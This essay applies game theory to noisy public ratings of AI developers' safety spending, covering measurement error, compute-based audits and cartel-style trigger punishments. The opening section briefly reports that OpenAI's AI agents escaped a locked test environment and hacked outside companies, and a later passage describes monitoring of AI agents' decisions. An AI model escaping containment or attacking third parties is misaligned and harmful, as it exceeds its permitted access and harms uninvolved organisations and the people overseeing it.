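# Noisy public ratings of AI developers' safety spending: when they sustain compliance and whom to exempt

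## Why rival developers under-spend on safety, and what a rating is meant to change

A small number of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier systems. Each decides how much money, staff time and computing power to devote to making its systems less likely to cause harm. This safety spending uses resources that could otherwise go toward making its next model more capable. Researchers have worried for about a decade that competition leads each developer to spend less on safety than it would like the whole industry, itself included, to spend. One possible remedy is a public rating, in which an outside body measures each developer's safety spending, with some error, and publishes a grade. Customers, investors, governments and other developers may then treat a poorly graded company worse. Game theory,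 the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help determine when that prospect would be enough to persuade a developer to spend more on safety.

A developer pays the whole cost of its own safety work but shares the benefits with others. A lower chance of disaster also protects rivals and bystanders, and a good record earns trust, and perhaps lighter regulation, for the whole industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to invest against harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. One developer's failures can also affect the others by leading to new rules that bind them all. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces growing calls for government intervention to a run of disclosures by individual labs, including OpenAI's report in July 2026 that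 its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies.

### The choice in a single period

Suppose a rating body recommends a minimum amount of safety spending per period to four developers, and a developer complies by spending at least that much. Before any benefit is counted, complying lowers a developer's payoff by 1 unit, which includes both the money spent and the ground lost to rivals while staff and chips are busy with safety work. It also brings a benefit worth 0.5 to each of the four developers, including the one that complied. These figures are invented and leave out harm to the public.

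| Rivals that comply | Payoff from complying | Payoff from under-spending |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

If all four comply, each earns 1 more per period than if none does. Yet in every row, a developer earns 0.5 more by under-spending than by complying. A developer that cares only about the current period therefore under-spends no matter what it expects the others to do, and all four earn 0.

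That outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. For example, when a whole crowd stands at a football match, everyone would see as well and be more comfortable sitting down, but whoever sits first sees nothing. The developers' game is a prisoner's dilemma because each does best by under-spending whatever the others do, yet all would be better off under joint restraint. Axios used that name for the labs' position in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition saying that competitive pressure kept any lab from slowing down alone.

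Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out the argument for AI safety in these terms. They write the choice between two companies as an inequality. A company complies if

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*,

where *p* is its estimate of the chance that the other complies, *a* is the payoff from complying together, *b* from complying alone, *c* from under-spending alone and *d* from under-spending together. Greater trust, meaning a higher *p*, is one of five factors that they expect to favour cooperation. The other four work through the payoffs. In the running example trust by itself achieves nothing. Treat the three rivals as a block and the left side comes to 1.5*p* − 0.5, the right side to 1.5*p*, so the shortfall is 0.5 at any level of trust. Something has to change what under-spending brings.

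Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race each other to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make companies in established industries pay for much of the harm they cause. They also separate safety from the many matters on which the public wants companies to compete. A price war, for example, is also a collective action problem for sellers, but buyers gain from it. When companies under-spend on safety, outsiders bear part of the damage. Developers can all keep up their safety spending and still compete on everything else.

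Some researchers question whether competition lowers safety spending. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that it can produce too much or too little, depending on how safety research pays compared with other research. For many kinds of accident, the paper argues, fierce competition should bring considerable investment, since a safer product is often a better one. The signs of neglect it cites, such as leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, concern catastrophic risks. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models everyday errors like toxic output or bad advice. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads firms that build products on a model to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The company that supplies the model may invest too little, because it does not collect the full value its safety work creates.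 Together, these papers suggest that the four-developer game fits best where customers do not reward safety spending, which includes much of the work against rare and very large harms.

Even there, one can object that a large enough disaster would ruin the developer as well. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Once capabilities outrun safety, both firms face a common risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, the two race. When it is high, both firms racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, but waiting for safety to catch up is. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. The firms in this model have no safety budget, but the lesson carries over to the example. If each unit a developer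 spent on safety returned more than 1 to the developer itself, there would be no dilemma and no need for a rating. The example assumes a return of 0.5, an empirical claim that a reader may doubt.

### What a continuing relationship changes

Developers interact repeatedly, over successive models and budgets, so each has something to lose. How much that potential loss matters today depends on the discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of payoff next period. Someone who is indifferent between £90 now and £100 in a year has a yearly discount factor of 0.9. The factor also accounts for the chance that the relationship ends before the later payoff arrives. A shopkeeper who is unsure of getting a new lease, for example, gives less weight to future profits from the shop. The running example uses a discount factor of 0.9.

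Suppose for the moment that everyone sees everyone's spending exactly, and that after any under-spending all four developers stop complying for good. A developer that always complies earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. One that under-spends now earns 1.5 and nothing afterwards. It gains 0.5 today and gives up future payoffs worth 9 today. The incentive condition, the inequality that makes complying pay at least as well as under-spending, is in general

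0.5 ≤ δ/(1 − δ),

with δ for the discount factor, and it holds whenever δ is at least one third. At 0.9 the threat could be far milder. A single period without cooperation costs 0.9 in today's terms, which already exceeds 0.5. There is also room for a much stronger temptation, because under the permanent threat compliance would survive a one-period gain of anything up to 9.

It is enough to check single departures, even though a developer could follow infinitely many longer plans, such as under-spending for three periods, complying for two and starting again. By the one-shot deviation principle, when payoffs are bounded and players discount the future, if no player can gain by departing from a strategy once and then returning to it, no player can gain from a longer pattern of departures either. For example, if skipping one month's rent and then paying on time never leaves a tenant better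 off, whatever the state of the account, then no schedule of skipped months does.

The test has to hold "whatever the state of the account", meaning after every history. In the example, that leaves two situations to check. While everyone complies, a developer that under-spends once gains 0.5 and loses 9. After cooperation has collapsed, a developer that complies once loses 0.5 and gains nothing in return. No developer wants to deviate in either situation, so nobody has to enforce the threat.

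Repetition makes compliance possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each developer expects the others to under-spend for ever, under-spending for ever is also an equilibrium, and the payoffs alone don't ensure that developers reach the better one. Askell and colleagues therefore claim only that repeated problems of this kind are generally easier to solve than one-off ones.

People respond to a rival's past conduct, at least in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who chose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. Unsafe moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and earned more in that round, but it raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied the race. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after every further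 round, which works like a discount factor of 0.8. Across 338 participants, the most robust predictor of an Unsafe choice was an Unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, after the two preregistered effects, of the level of risk and of participants' attitudes to risk, failed to appear. If it holds for companies, the threat of retaliation is real, and a mistaken report of under-spending could lead rivals to under-spend in response.

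### Observing conduct with error

Participants in that experiment saw what their opponents had chosen, but developers do not see each other's safety budgets, and outsiders can measure them only roughly. Both rely on signals, which are imperfect indications of conduct. Everyone sees a public signal, like the hygiene grade in a restaurant window, while a private signal reaches only one party, like a diner's upset stomach the next morning.

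The difference matters because developers need to coordinate penalties. If one developer privately concludes that a rival has under-spent and cuts its own spending in response, the other two, who don't know why, see it under-spending without provocation. A published grade gives all of them the same event to respond to, even when the grade is wrong.

A rating can be wrong in two ways. The rating body can raise a false alarm, measuring a compliant developer as non-compliant, or it can miss a non-compliant developer. The detection rate is the probability that it measures a non-compliant developer as non-compliant, and one minus this rate is the chance that under-spending goes undetected. Neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone, because a grade deters under-spending only to the extent that under-spending makes a low grade more likely than compliance does. If the body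 gave every developer a low grade, it would detect all under-spending but deter none.

### What a rating does, and what it leaves to others

Xu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2012), in *Designing Rating Systems to Promote Mutual Security for Interconnected Networks*, built a rating system on these foundations for the separately run networks that make up the Internet. A network can filter its outgoing traffic to spare others its viruses and spam. Filtering costs the sender money and protects only the receivers, so a self-interested network does not filter in any single period. In their design, a rating agency monitors each network, rates it high or low, and recommends that other networks filter the traffic they send to low-rated networks less carefully. The agency typically cannot enforce these recommendations. Xu and colleagues use the one-shot deviation principle to find when networks will follow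 them anyway, comparing what a network saves by skipping one period's investment with what it expects to lose later from a worse rating.

A rating of AI developers would divide the work in the same way. The rating body would report and recommend, and others would impose the consequences. A developer would still save 0.5 by under-spending, but the resulting grade would lead to a later loss.

The restaurant example also helps distinguish ratings from other instruments. Posting the kitchen's own cleaning log is disclosure, and readers must judge for themselves whether the log is honest and whether it describes a clean kitchen. An inspector who examines the kitchen is carrying out an audit, which establishes facts but may never lead to a published grade. The rating is the letter grade displayed in the window. The restaurant needs a licence to open, and a fine takes money from it directly; both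 require an authority with legal power.

Recent proposals for AI include most of these. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give independent evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops so that they can monitor safety practices. This audit could feed a rating, but it produces no grade and attaches no penalty. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses a legal minimum level of safety with strict penalties. A minimum that binds both the creator of a general-purpose model and the specialists who adapt it can leave all of them better off, because each can count on the other to do its part. A weak minimum that binds only the specialists can reduce safety, because the creator cuts its effort and relies on them to make up the difference. A rating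 is meant to provide the same mutual assurance without legal force, so its effect depends on whether anyone acts on a low grade.

### Three things "exemption" can mean

A rating body might decide not to hold every developer to the same recommendation. Calling this an exemption is ambiguous because the term could refer to any of three arrangements, which can lead to the same spending but quite different public records.

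If a developer is released from the recommended spending, the rating body advises it not to spend but still measures and grades it. Xu and colleagues use release in this sense. A network that they advise not to invest complies by not investing, and can keep a high rating. If a developer is released from measurement, the recommendation still applies, but nobody checks whether the developer follows it, and it gets no grade. If a developer is released from the penalty, it is graded like everyone else, but others agree not to treat it worse for a low grade.

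In the running example, exempting a developer from the spending, the measurement, or the penalty has the same effect on conduct. The exempt developer has no future loss to fear, so it under-spends unless something outside the game, such as liability, deters it. If measurement is accurate, its public grade is high when it is exempt from the spending, absent when it is exempt from measurement, and low when it is exempt from the penalty. All three exemptions also reduce the group's total payoff by the same amount. With one developer exempt and three complying, the exempt one earns 1.5 and each of the others 0.5, so the total falls from 4 to 3 per period. Exemption can be worth that loss only if it brings a gain elsewhere. The possible gain is a reduction in efficiency loss, which is the payoff lost when measurement errors lead to penalties on compliant participants.

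Two questions remain open. The first is whether a public rating based on error-prone measurement can make adequate safety spending each developer's own best choice, and how much efficiency would be lost. The second is whether the rating body should exempt some developers. Xu and colleagues worked out the second question for computer networks, where the members, harms and penalties differ from those of frontier AI.

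## What counts as safety spending, and how accurately outsiders can measure it

A rating body has to decide what counts as safety spending before it can grade the four developers in the running example. Figures published by real developers show how hard this is. In 2023 OpenAI promised one kind of safety research 20% of the computing power it then had. In August 2026 it put the computing power needed for new safety monitoring at about 20%. A month later Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research and development (R&D) computing power went to safety research. These figures are percentages of different things and cover different work, so they can't show which company spends more.

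### Money, staff, computing power and publications

A rating body could count any of four things.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | How it can overstate safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Salaries, chips and outside contracts, in one unit | Income lost by delaying a release | Shared costs charged to safety |
| Staff | People hired to work on safety | Safety work by other engineers | New job titles for old work |
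| Share of computing power | Experiments, tests and monitoring that run on chips | Work that needs few chips, such as guarding buildings | Mixed projects labelled as safety |
| Share of publications | Research the company chooses to release | Confidential work, and the size of each project | Many small safety papers |

Money would be the most complete measure, but a developer's accounts need not separate safety from other spending. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, draws on Anthropic's registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, in which Anthropic says it plans and assesses its computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Based on the filing, Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and at least 73% of its computing spending in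 the first half of that year went to something other than paying customers. If all of that was research, relabeling 1% of it as safety would add about $40 million a quarter to reported safety spending.

Staff numbers are easier to collect, but they depend on job titles, and the same engineer may protect a model from theft one week and speed up its training the next. Outsiders also can't tell from a headcount whether safety researchers can get the chips their experiments need.

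Publications are the only one of the four that anyone can count without the company's help. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog analysis published in January, covered 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Its author used a language model to classify each title as safety, capabilities (making models more powerful) or something else, then estimated how each company's safety share had changed over time. Anthropic's share clearly fell, OpenAI's rose, and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. But the author points out that Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as ever while its product teams publish more. The count also gives a year-long project the same weight as a short note, and it compares posts on two companies' websites with a third company's index of papers. A developer could raise its score without doing more research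 by splitting its safety results into smaller papers.

Computing power has the advantage that chips are physical objects, so outsiders can check how many there are and how long they run. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic called computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. The company also acknowledged that safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model, so a low share of computing power devoted to safety doesn't by itself mean little effort.

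### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the share of computing power spent on safety research as one of three indicators. The other two are how much of its research AI carries out and how well the company oversees its AI agents. The computing figure covers 13 to 20 July 2026. Safety research took about 6% of the computing power used for AI R&D, and about 12% of the computing power used for R&D that AI itself carried out, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the computing power that runs its safety classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's use for danger.

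The 6% figure comes from best-effort labels for a single week, as Gan notes, and large, irregular training runs can distort a weekly figure. If a safety team uses 6 of 100 units of computing power one week and a training run adds 50 units the next, the team's share falls to 4% even though its work hasn't changed. Comparisons between companies also lack a common method and independent checks, as IT之家 reported. The independent evaluators whom Anthropic plans to admit could provide such checks, since they are also meant to monitor these figures.

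OpenAI's August 2026 figure covers only the company's riskiest work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, explains that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that work uses. This does not mean that OpenAI spends a fifth of all its computing power on safety. If the monitored work had used 30% of the total, for instance, the monitoring would add 6% to the company's total use.

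At the same time, OpenAI announced a measure that may have cost more. It had stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, and its largest planned training run remained on hold. Anthropic's registration statement also mentions delaying releases so that safety measures could keep up. A developer that forgoes income in this way spends nothing extra on safety research, so it would get no credit in a rating based on spending.

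OpenAI's 2023 pledge shows that a percentage means little without a timetable and someone to check it. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much more capable than humans. Because that amount was fixed, it would shrink as a share of OpenAI's total as the company added chips. If total computing power grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it. OpenAI published no yearly schedule, so outsiders could not tell whether it was on track. In May 2024 both leaders of the team responsible left, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised share.

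No agreed target has replaced the pledge. According to Gan, Bengio and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to monitor their models and submit their controls to independent auditors, but it does not require them to devote a set amount of computing power to safety research.

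### Where safety work ends and capabilities work begins

Much research serves both safety and product development. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it less likely to do something its user did not want and easier to sell. A developer that may count all such work as safety can meet almost any target without changing what it does, but a rule that excludes all of it gives the developer no credit for some of its most useful safety work.

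In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (November 2026), Westover and Sheffield proposed a definition. They want to slow AI progress by limiting the computing power that companies put into capabilities, and they set three requirements for a definition. First, restricting the activities it covers should slow progress substantially. Second, this should hold even if companies adjust or redescribe their work to escape the definition. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

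A simple definition that counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work passes all three tests. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one because it leaves companies free to use the rest of their computing power on safety, and because serving outside customers spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. They would still rather label harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work pass as something else. If experts could not agree on the exceptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development, one or both could be dropped.

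This preference makes sense for a limit on capabilities, but in a safety rating it would cause false alarms, because a developer that meets its target partly through mixed projects would appear to fall short. The developer would also have a reason to replace those projects with research that has no commercial use, even where the mixed projects reduced risk more. A rating body that adopts a narrow definition should therefore require a lower share than it would under a broad one.

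Judging by Gan's model, the boundary may deserve more of a rating body's attention than one might expect. In the model, a regulator must fix how a developer divides its computing power before knowing how safety research works. In the main case, the regulator's rule can leave the probability of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than the best rule of the same simple kind chosen with full knowledge. Finding out beforehand whether safety work also advances capabilities would eliminate that gap, while finding out whether safety research is unusually unproductive would not reduce it. The size of the gap depends on risk figures that Gan assumed, but the reason for it is more general. If safety work also speeds up progress, it sacrifices less progress than it seems to, and the regulator could have asked for more of it.

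### Audited disclosures of computing power

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could produce a figure that outsiders can check. The company would log every job that runs on its chips, including who started it, which type of chip it used and how long it ran. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI tools and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and other work. Any job that advances capabilities at all would count as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify them.

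The published report would include an estimated error rate, a list of discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of a random sample of, say, 30 projects from outside the capabilities group, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the computing power outside the capabilities group belonged in it, the chance that at least one sampled project was mislabelled would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If only 2% did, the chance would be 45%. Readers would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description.

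Dean and Larsen illustrate their scheme with an invented company that uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities R&D, 19% for serving customers, 4% for classifiers that guard against misuse and 4% for other R&D. Another 7% is idle, and the remaining 2% serves customers in ways that feed back into training. If the other R&D is all safety research, the company devotes 4% of its total computing power to safety research, or about 6% of its R&D computing power. Counting the classifiers as safety spending raises the share to 8% of the total, or about 11% of R&D and classifiers combined. The company would therefore meet a 10% requirement under only the last of these four definitions.

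The denominator can also shift over time. According to estimates Gan collected, OpenAI spent about three quarters of its computing budget on R&D in 2024 and about half in 2025. If a company kept safety at 10% of R&D through such a change, safety would fall from 7.5% to 5% of its total computing spending.

Dean and Larsen consider their basic audit method too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to misreport. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then, but their summary of this estimate does not state what the 6% is a percentage of. If it means 6 percentage points of a company's total computing power, an audit could still establish whether capabilities work had fallen from 64% to around 20%, the kind of change they want to verify. It would be nearly useless for checking a safety share of 4%, because the possible error would be larger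 than the share itself. If it means 6% of the quantity being measured, a reported 4% would indicate a true share between about 3.8% and 4.2%, which is accurate enough for any rating. In the version on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Larsen and Dean (2026) add that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

Honest companies can get their totals wrong too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a check in which auditors add up all the verified uses of a data centre's chips and compare the sum with the computation the chips could have performed. The two may not match, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Without counting the repeats, an operator might report a training run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed one and a half times as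 many.

Without access of this kind, an outside body must rely on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute, whose AI Safety Index grades developers, acknowledges that it cannot see what they invest in security. An outside body that does have access may be unable to publish the evidence behind its conclusions. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined internal evidence on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance. METR also found that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. A safety rating based on confidential records would probably face the same restriction, and rivals would have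 to decide whether to trust a grade they could not check.

### From measurement error to a public grade

Suppose the rating body in the running example requires each developer to devote 10% of its R&D computing power to safety. The body's measurement equals the true share plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. About two thirds of measurements therefore fall within 2 points of the true share. The 10% requirement and the 2-point standard deviation are invented.

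If the body gave a low grade to every developer measured below 10%, half of all compliant developers would receive one. It therefore sets a lower pass mark, 7.4%. A developer that really spends 10% gets a low grade only if the error is worse than −2.6 points, which is 1.3 standard deviations. The probability of that is

Φ((7.4 − 10)/2) = Φ(−1.3) ≈ 0.10,

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The false-alarm rate is thus 10%. A developer that spends exactly 7.4% falls below the mark half the time, so the detection rate is 50%. From here on, under-spending in the running example means spending 7.4%, and it still brings the developer the 0.5 units it gained before.

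A rating deters under-spending if the saving is no larger than the added chance of a low grade multiplied by the loss from a low grade. Assuming the saving is proportional to the shortfall, the same formula gives the smallest loss that would deter each shortfall.

| True safety share | Chance of a low grade | Saving | Loss needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | – |
| 9% | 21% | 0.19 | 1.7 |
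| 7.4% | 50% | 0.50 | 1.2 |
| 6% | 76% | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| 4% | 96% | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| 0% | almost 100% | 1.92 | 2.1 |

A loss of 1.5 would stop a developer from cutting its share to 7.4%, 6% or 4%, but not to 9%. Cutting one point saves little, but it adds even less risk, because measurements slightly below 10% are common among compliant developers. For very small shortfalls, the necessary loss rises to about 2.2. Spending nothing is also hard to deter, because further cuts keep saving money after a low grade is almost certain. The rating body can solve that problem by giving extremely low measurements a harsher grade, which a compliant developer would hardly ever receive. It has no comparable way to single out small shortfalls. With a loss of 1.5 and this harsher grade, a developer's best choice would be a share of about 9.3%, so a body that needs 10% might have to ask for somewhat more.

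Raising the pass mark catches more underspending but also produces more false alarms. At a pass mark of 8.7%, the detection rate for a developer spending 7.4% would rise to 74%, but 26% of compliant developers would get a low grade. More accurate measurement reduces both kinds of mistake. If the standard deviation fell to 1 point, the same pass mark would keep the false alarm rate at 10% and raise the detection rate to 90%.

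All of this assumes that errors are random and equally likely in either direction, but relabelling always pushes the figure up. If a developer spends 7.4% on safety and the rating body also counts 2.6 points of ordinary product work, the developer's measured spending averages 10%. The developer then gets a low grade no more often than a compliant one, and no penalty, however severe, gives it a reason to spend more. Measuring for longer reduces random error but not this bias. A rating body with a limited budget may therefore gain more from a clear definition and a few careful project reviews than from a more precise count of chip hours.

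### Whether spending is a good proxy for safety

Even a perfect measure of the share a developer spends on safety would not show how safe its systems are. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them, and showed how rewarding the measurable tasks may do harm. For example, a school that pays teachers according to test scores may get higher scores but less teaching of what the tests leave out.

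Take one measured task and one unmeasured task. In their model, the best strength of reward for the measured task is proportional to

*B*₁ − *k·B*₂.

Here *B*₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, *B*₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and *k* is the amount of unmeasured work the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured work. The reward should be weaker still if the measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.

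For an AI developer, the measured task might be using chips to run safety experiments, and the unmeasured one might be taking enough time to decide whether to release a model. Suppose an extra unit of experiments is worth 1 and an extra unit of care over releases is worth 2. If each extra unit of experiments displaces 0.3 units of care, the expression equals 0.4, and a moderate reward is worthwhile. If it displaces 0.5 units, the expression equals zero, and the rating body should not reward the experiments. Experiments may instead make managers more careful by revealing problems. In that case *k* is negative, and the reward should be stronger than the value of the experiments alone would justify.

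The argument applies only if the developer would take some unmeasured care without being rewarded for it, since otherwise there is nothing to displace. A narrow rating could therefore worsen the conduct only of developers that already delay releases voluntarily. Grading several inputs together, such as computing power, security staff and time spent on testing before release, would leave less unmeasured but would cause more disputes over what counts.

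A rating body could instead grade outcomes. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a similar proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Developers would adopt common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor their models had reached a given milestone. Such a rule would let a developer move ahead once it reached the milestone, however little it had spent, and would give no credit for spending on useless research.

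Outcomes can be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's September 2026 release included oversight figures, which IT之家 also reported. In August the company's real-time monitor blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions by AI agents. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and staff reviewed the 50 or so most serious. A low rate of blocked actions could mean the agents behave well or the monitor misses a great deal. If a grade depended on that rate, a developer could raise its grade by making its monitor less strict.

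Disasters, the outcome that matters most, are also too rare to grade developers by. Suppose under-spending doubled the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 2%. A compliant developer would avoid disaster in 99% of years and an under-spending one in 98%, a difference of one percentage point. In the running example, the noisy measure of spending separates the two by 40 percentage points.

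## Punishing the whole industry after a bad signal: Green–Porter trigger strategies

Four developers that cannot fine each other can still threaten to all stop complying for a while if any of them receives a low grade. Economists first analysed threats of this kind in cartels, groups of firms that agree to produce less so that prices stay high. Each member gains by secretly producing more, and the others see only a noisy sign that someone has done so. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how a cartel can still sustain cooperation, and why that cooperation has to break down from time to time even if every member keeps to the agreement.

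### A cartel whose members hide their output

In the model, firms sell identical goods, and each chooses its output privately. Everyone sees the market price, which depends on total output and on random changes in demand that no firm observes. From a low price alone, firms can't tell whether demand was weak or somebody overproduced.

The firms settle on a restricted output for each member, a trigger price and a length of time. They keep to their restricted outputs while the price stays at or above the trigger. When it falls below, they all switch to their Cournot outputs, the amounts each would choose to maximize its current profit, taking the others' output as given. They produce these amounts for the agreed time, whatever the price does, and then return to the restricted outputs until the price next falls below the trigger. The Cournot phase is called the reversion, and it looks like a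 price war to outsiders.

Flatmates who split a heating bill face the same difficulty, because a bill above £200 may mean that someone left the radiators on or that the month was cold. They might agree that nobody has to economise for two months after any such bill.

Whether a firm sticks to the agreement depends on what membership is worth to it. Let *π*c be its expected profit in a cooperative period, *π*r its expected profit in a reversion period, *T* the number of reversion periods, and *F* the chance that the price falls below the trigger when everyone complies. The value *V* of membership at the start of a cooperative period is then

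*V* = *π*c + δ(1 − *F*)·*V* + *F*·[(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)·*π*r + δᵀ⁺¹·*V*].

The firm earns *π*c now. If the price holds up, it starts the next period in the same position. If not, it sits through *T* poor periods before it gets back there. Solving for *V* gives

*V* = *π*r/(1 − δ) + (*π*c − *π*r)/(1 − δ + (δ − δᵀ⁺¹)·*F*).

The first term is what the firm would earn if the cartel had never existed. The second is the extra value of belonging to the cartel, which shrinks as reversions become more likely or last longer.

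A firm that produces slightly more than its share immediately earns more, but it also raises *F*, and therefore the risk of losing that extra value for *T* periods. Because firms in the model can adjust output by any small amount, the incentive condition requires that each firm's gain from producing slightly more exactly equal its expected loss from the added risk of a reversion.

### Price wars without cheating

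When that condition holds, no firm ever overproduces. Each firm can work out that its rivals' best choice is to comply, so when the price falls, they all know that demand was weak, but they still start the price war.

A firm has no reason to restrict its output during the price war, since its Cournot output is its best response to the others' Cournot outputs. Green and Porter explain that the firms start the war after a low price, even though none of them has ever cheated, because they all understand its purpose. If low prices had no consequences, each firm would do better by overproducing in ordinary periods, and the agreement would collapse. Similarly, flatmates who forgave every high bill because it had been a cold month would soon have no reason to turn the heating down.

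This answer is less convincing if the firms can talk. After a low price, all of them would gain by agreeing to skip the price war, and if they expect to reach that agreement every time, the threat of a war won't deter cheating. The model explains why a price war is consistent with each firm's interests, but not what stops the firms from agreeing to call it off. AI developers talk to each other and to governments constantly, so the problem is at least as serious for them.

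### The same threat among AI developers

In the running example, the published grades replace the market price. A compliant developer gets a low grade 10% of the time and an under-spending one 50% of the time. Suppose that whenever any developer gets a low grade, all developers under-spend for the next *T* periods and earn 0 in each.

To see the effect of numbers, let *n* be the number of developers, and keep the payoff from joint compliance at 1 and the gain from under-spending at 0.5. If all comply, the chance of at least one low grade is

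*q* = 1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is 34% for four developers. One developer's under-spending raises this chance only if none of the others has already received a low grade by mistake. The increase is therefore

*D* = (0.5 − 0.1) × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹,

or 29 percentage points for four. Since a reversion pays nothing, the value of cooperating is

*V* = 1/(1 − δ + δ*q*(1 − δᵀ)),

and complying is each developer's best choice if

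0.5 ≤ δ*D*(1 − δᵀ)·*V*.

The right-hand side is the added chance of a reversion multiplied by what the reversion costs in today's terms. Substituting for *V*, setting δ to 0.9 and rearranging gives

1 − 0.9ᵀ ≥ 0.05/(0.9 × (*D* − 0.5*q*)).

With four developers, the right-hand side is 0.464. The left-hand side is 0.410 with five periods of reversion and 0.469 with six, so reversion must last at least six periods. Reversions last *T* periods and cooperative spells last 1/*q* periods on average, so developers spend a share *Tq*/(1 + *Tq*) of their time in reversion, which is 67% with four developers.

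| Developers | Chance of a low grade when all comply | Added chance if one under-spends | Reversion needed | Time in reversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 36 points | 3 periods | 36% |
| 3 | 27% | 32 points | 4 periods | 52% |
| 4 | 34% | 29 points | 6 periods | 67% |
| 5 | 41% | 26 points | 32 periods | 93% |
| 6 | 47% | 24 points | no length suffices | – |

Each extra developer makes compliance harder to sustain, because it adds another source of false alarms and makes the other developers' conduct matter less, since a reversion is more likely whatever they do. With six developers, the right-hand side of the condition is about 29, while the left-hand side can never exceed 1. Even a permanent collapse would lower an under-spending developer's expected payoff by only 0.41, less than the 0.5 it saves. The scheme would work for six developers if they were much more patient, with a discount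 factor above 0.996, but no discount factor would make it work for seven.

Patience does little to reduce the waste, however. With four developers, a reversion must lower each developer's payoff by at least 0.5/0.29, or about 1.7, to deter under-spending. Even when all developers comply, a reversion follows 34% of cooperative periods, so false alarms lower each developer's payoff by about 0.59 per cooperative period, leaving an average of 0.41 instead of 1. The discount factor does not appear in this calculation. Shorter reversions are enough to deter more patient developers, but the efficiency loss stays the same unless the rating becomes more accurate or the developers choose a different trigger.

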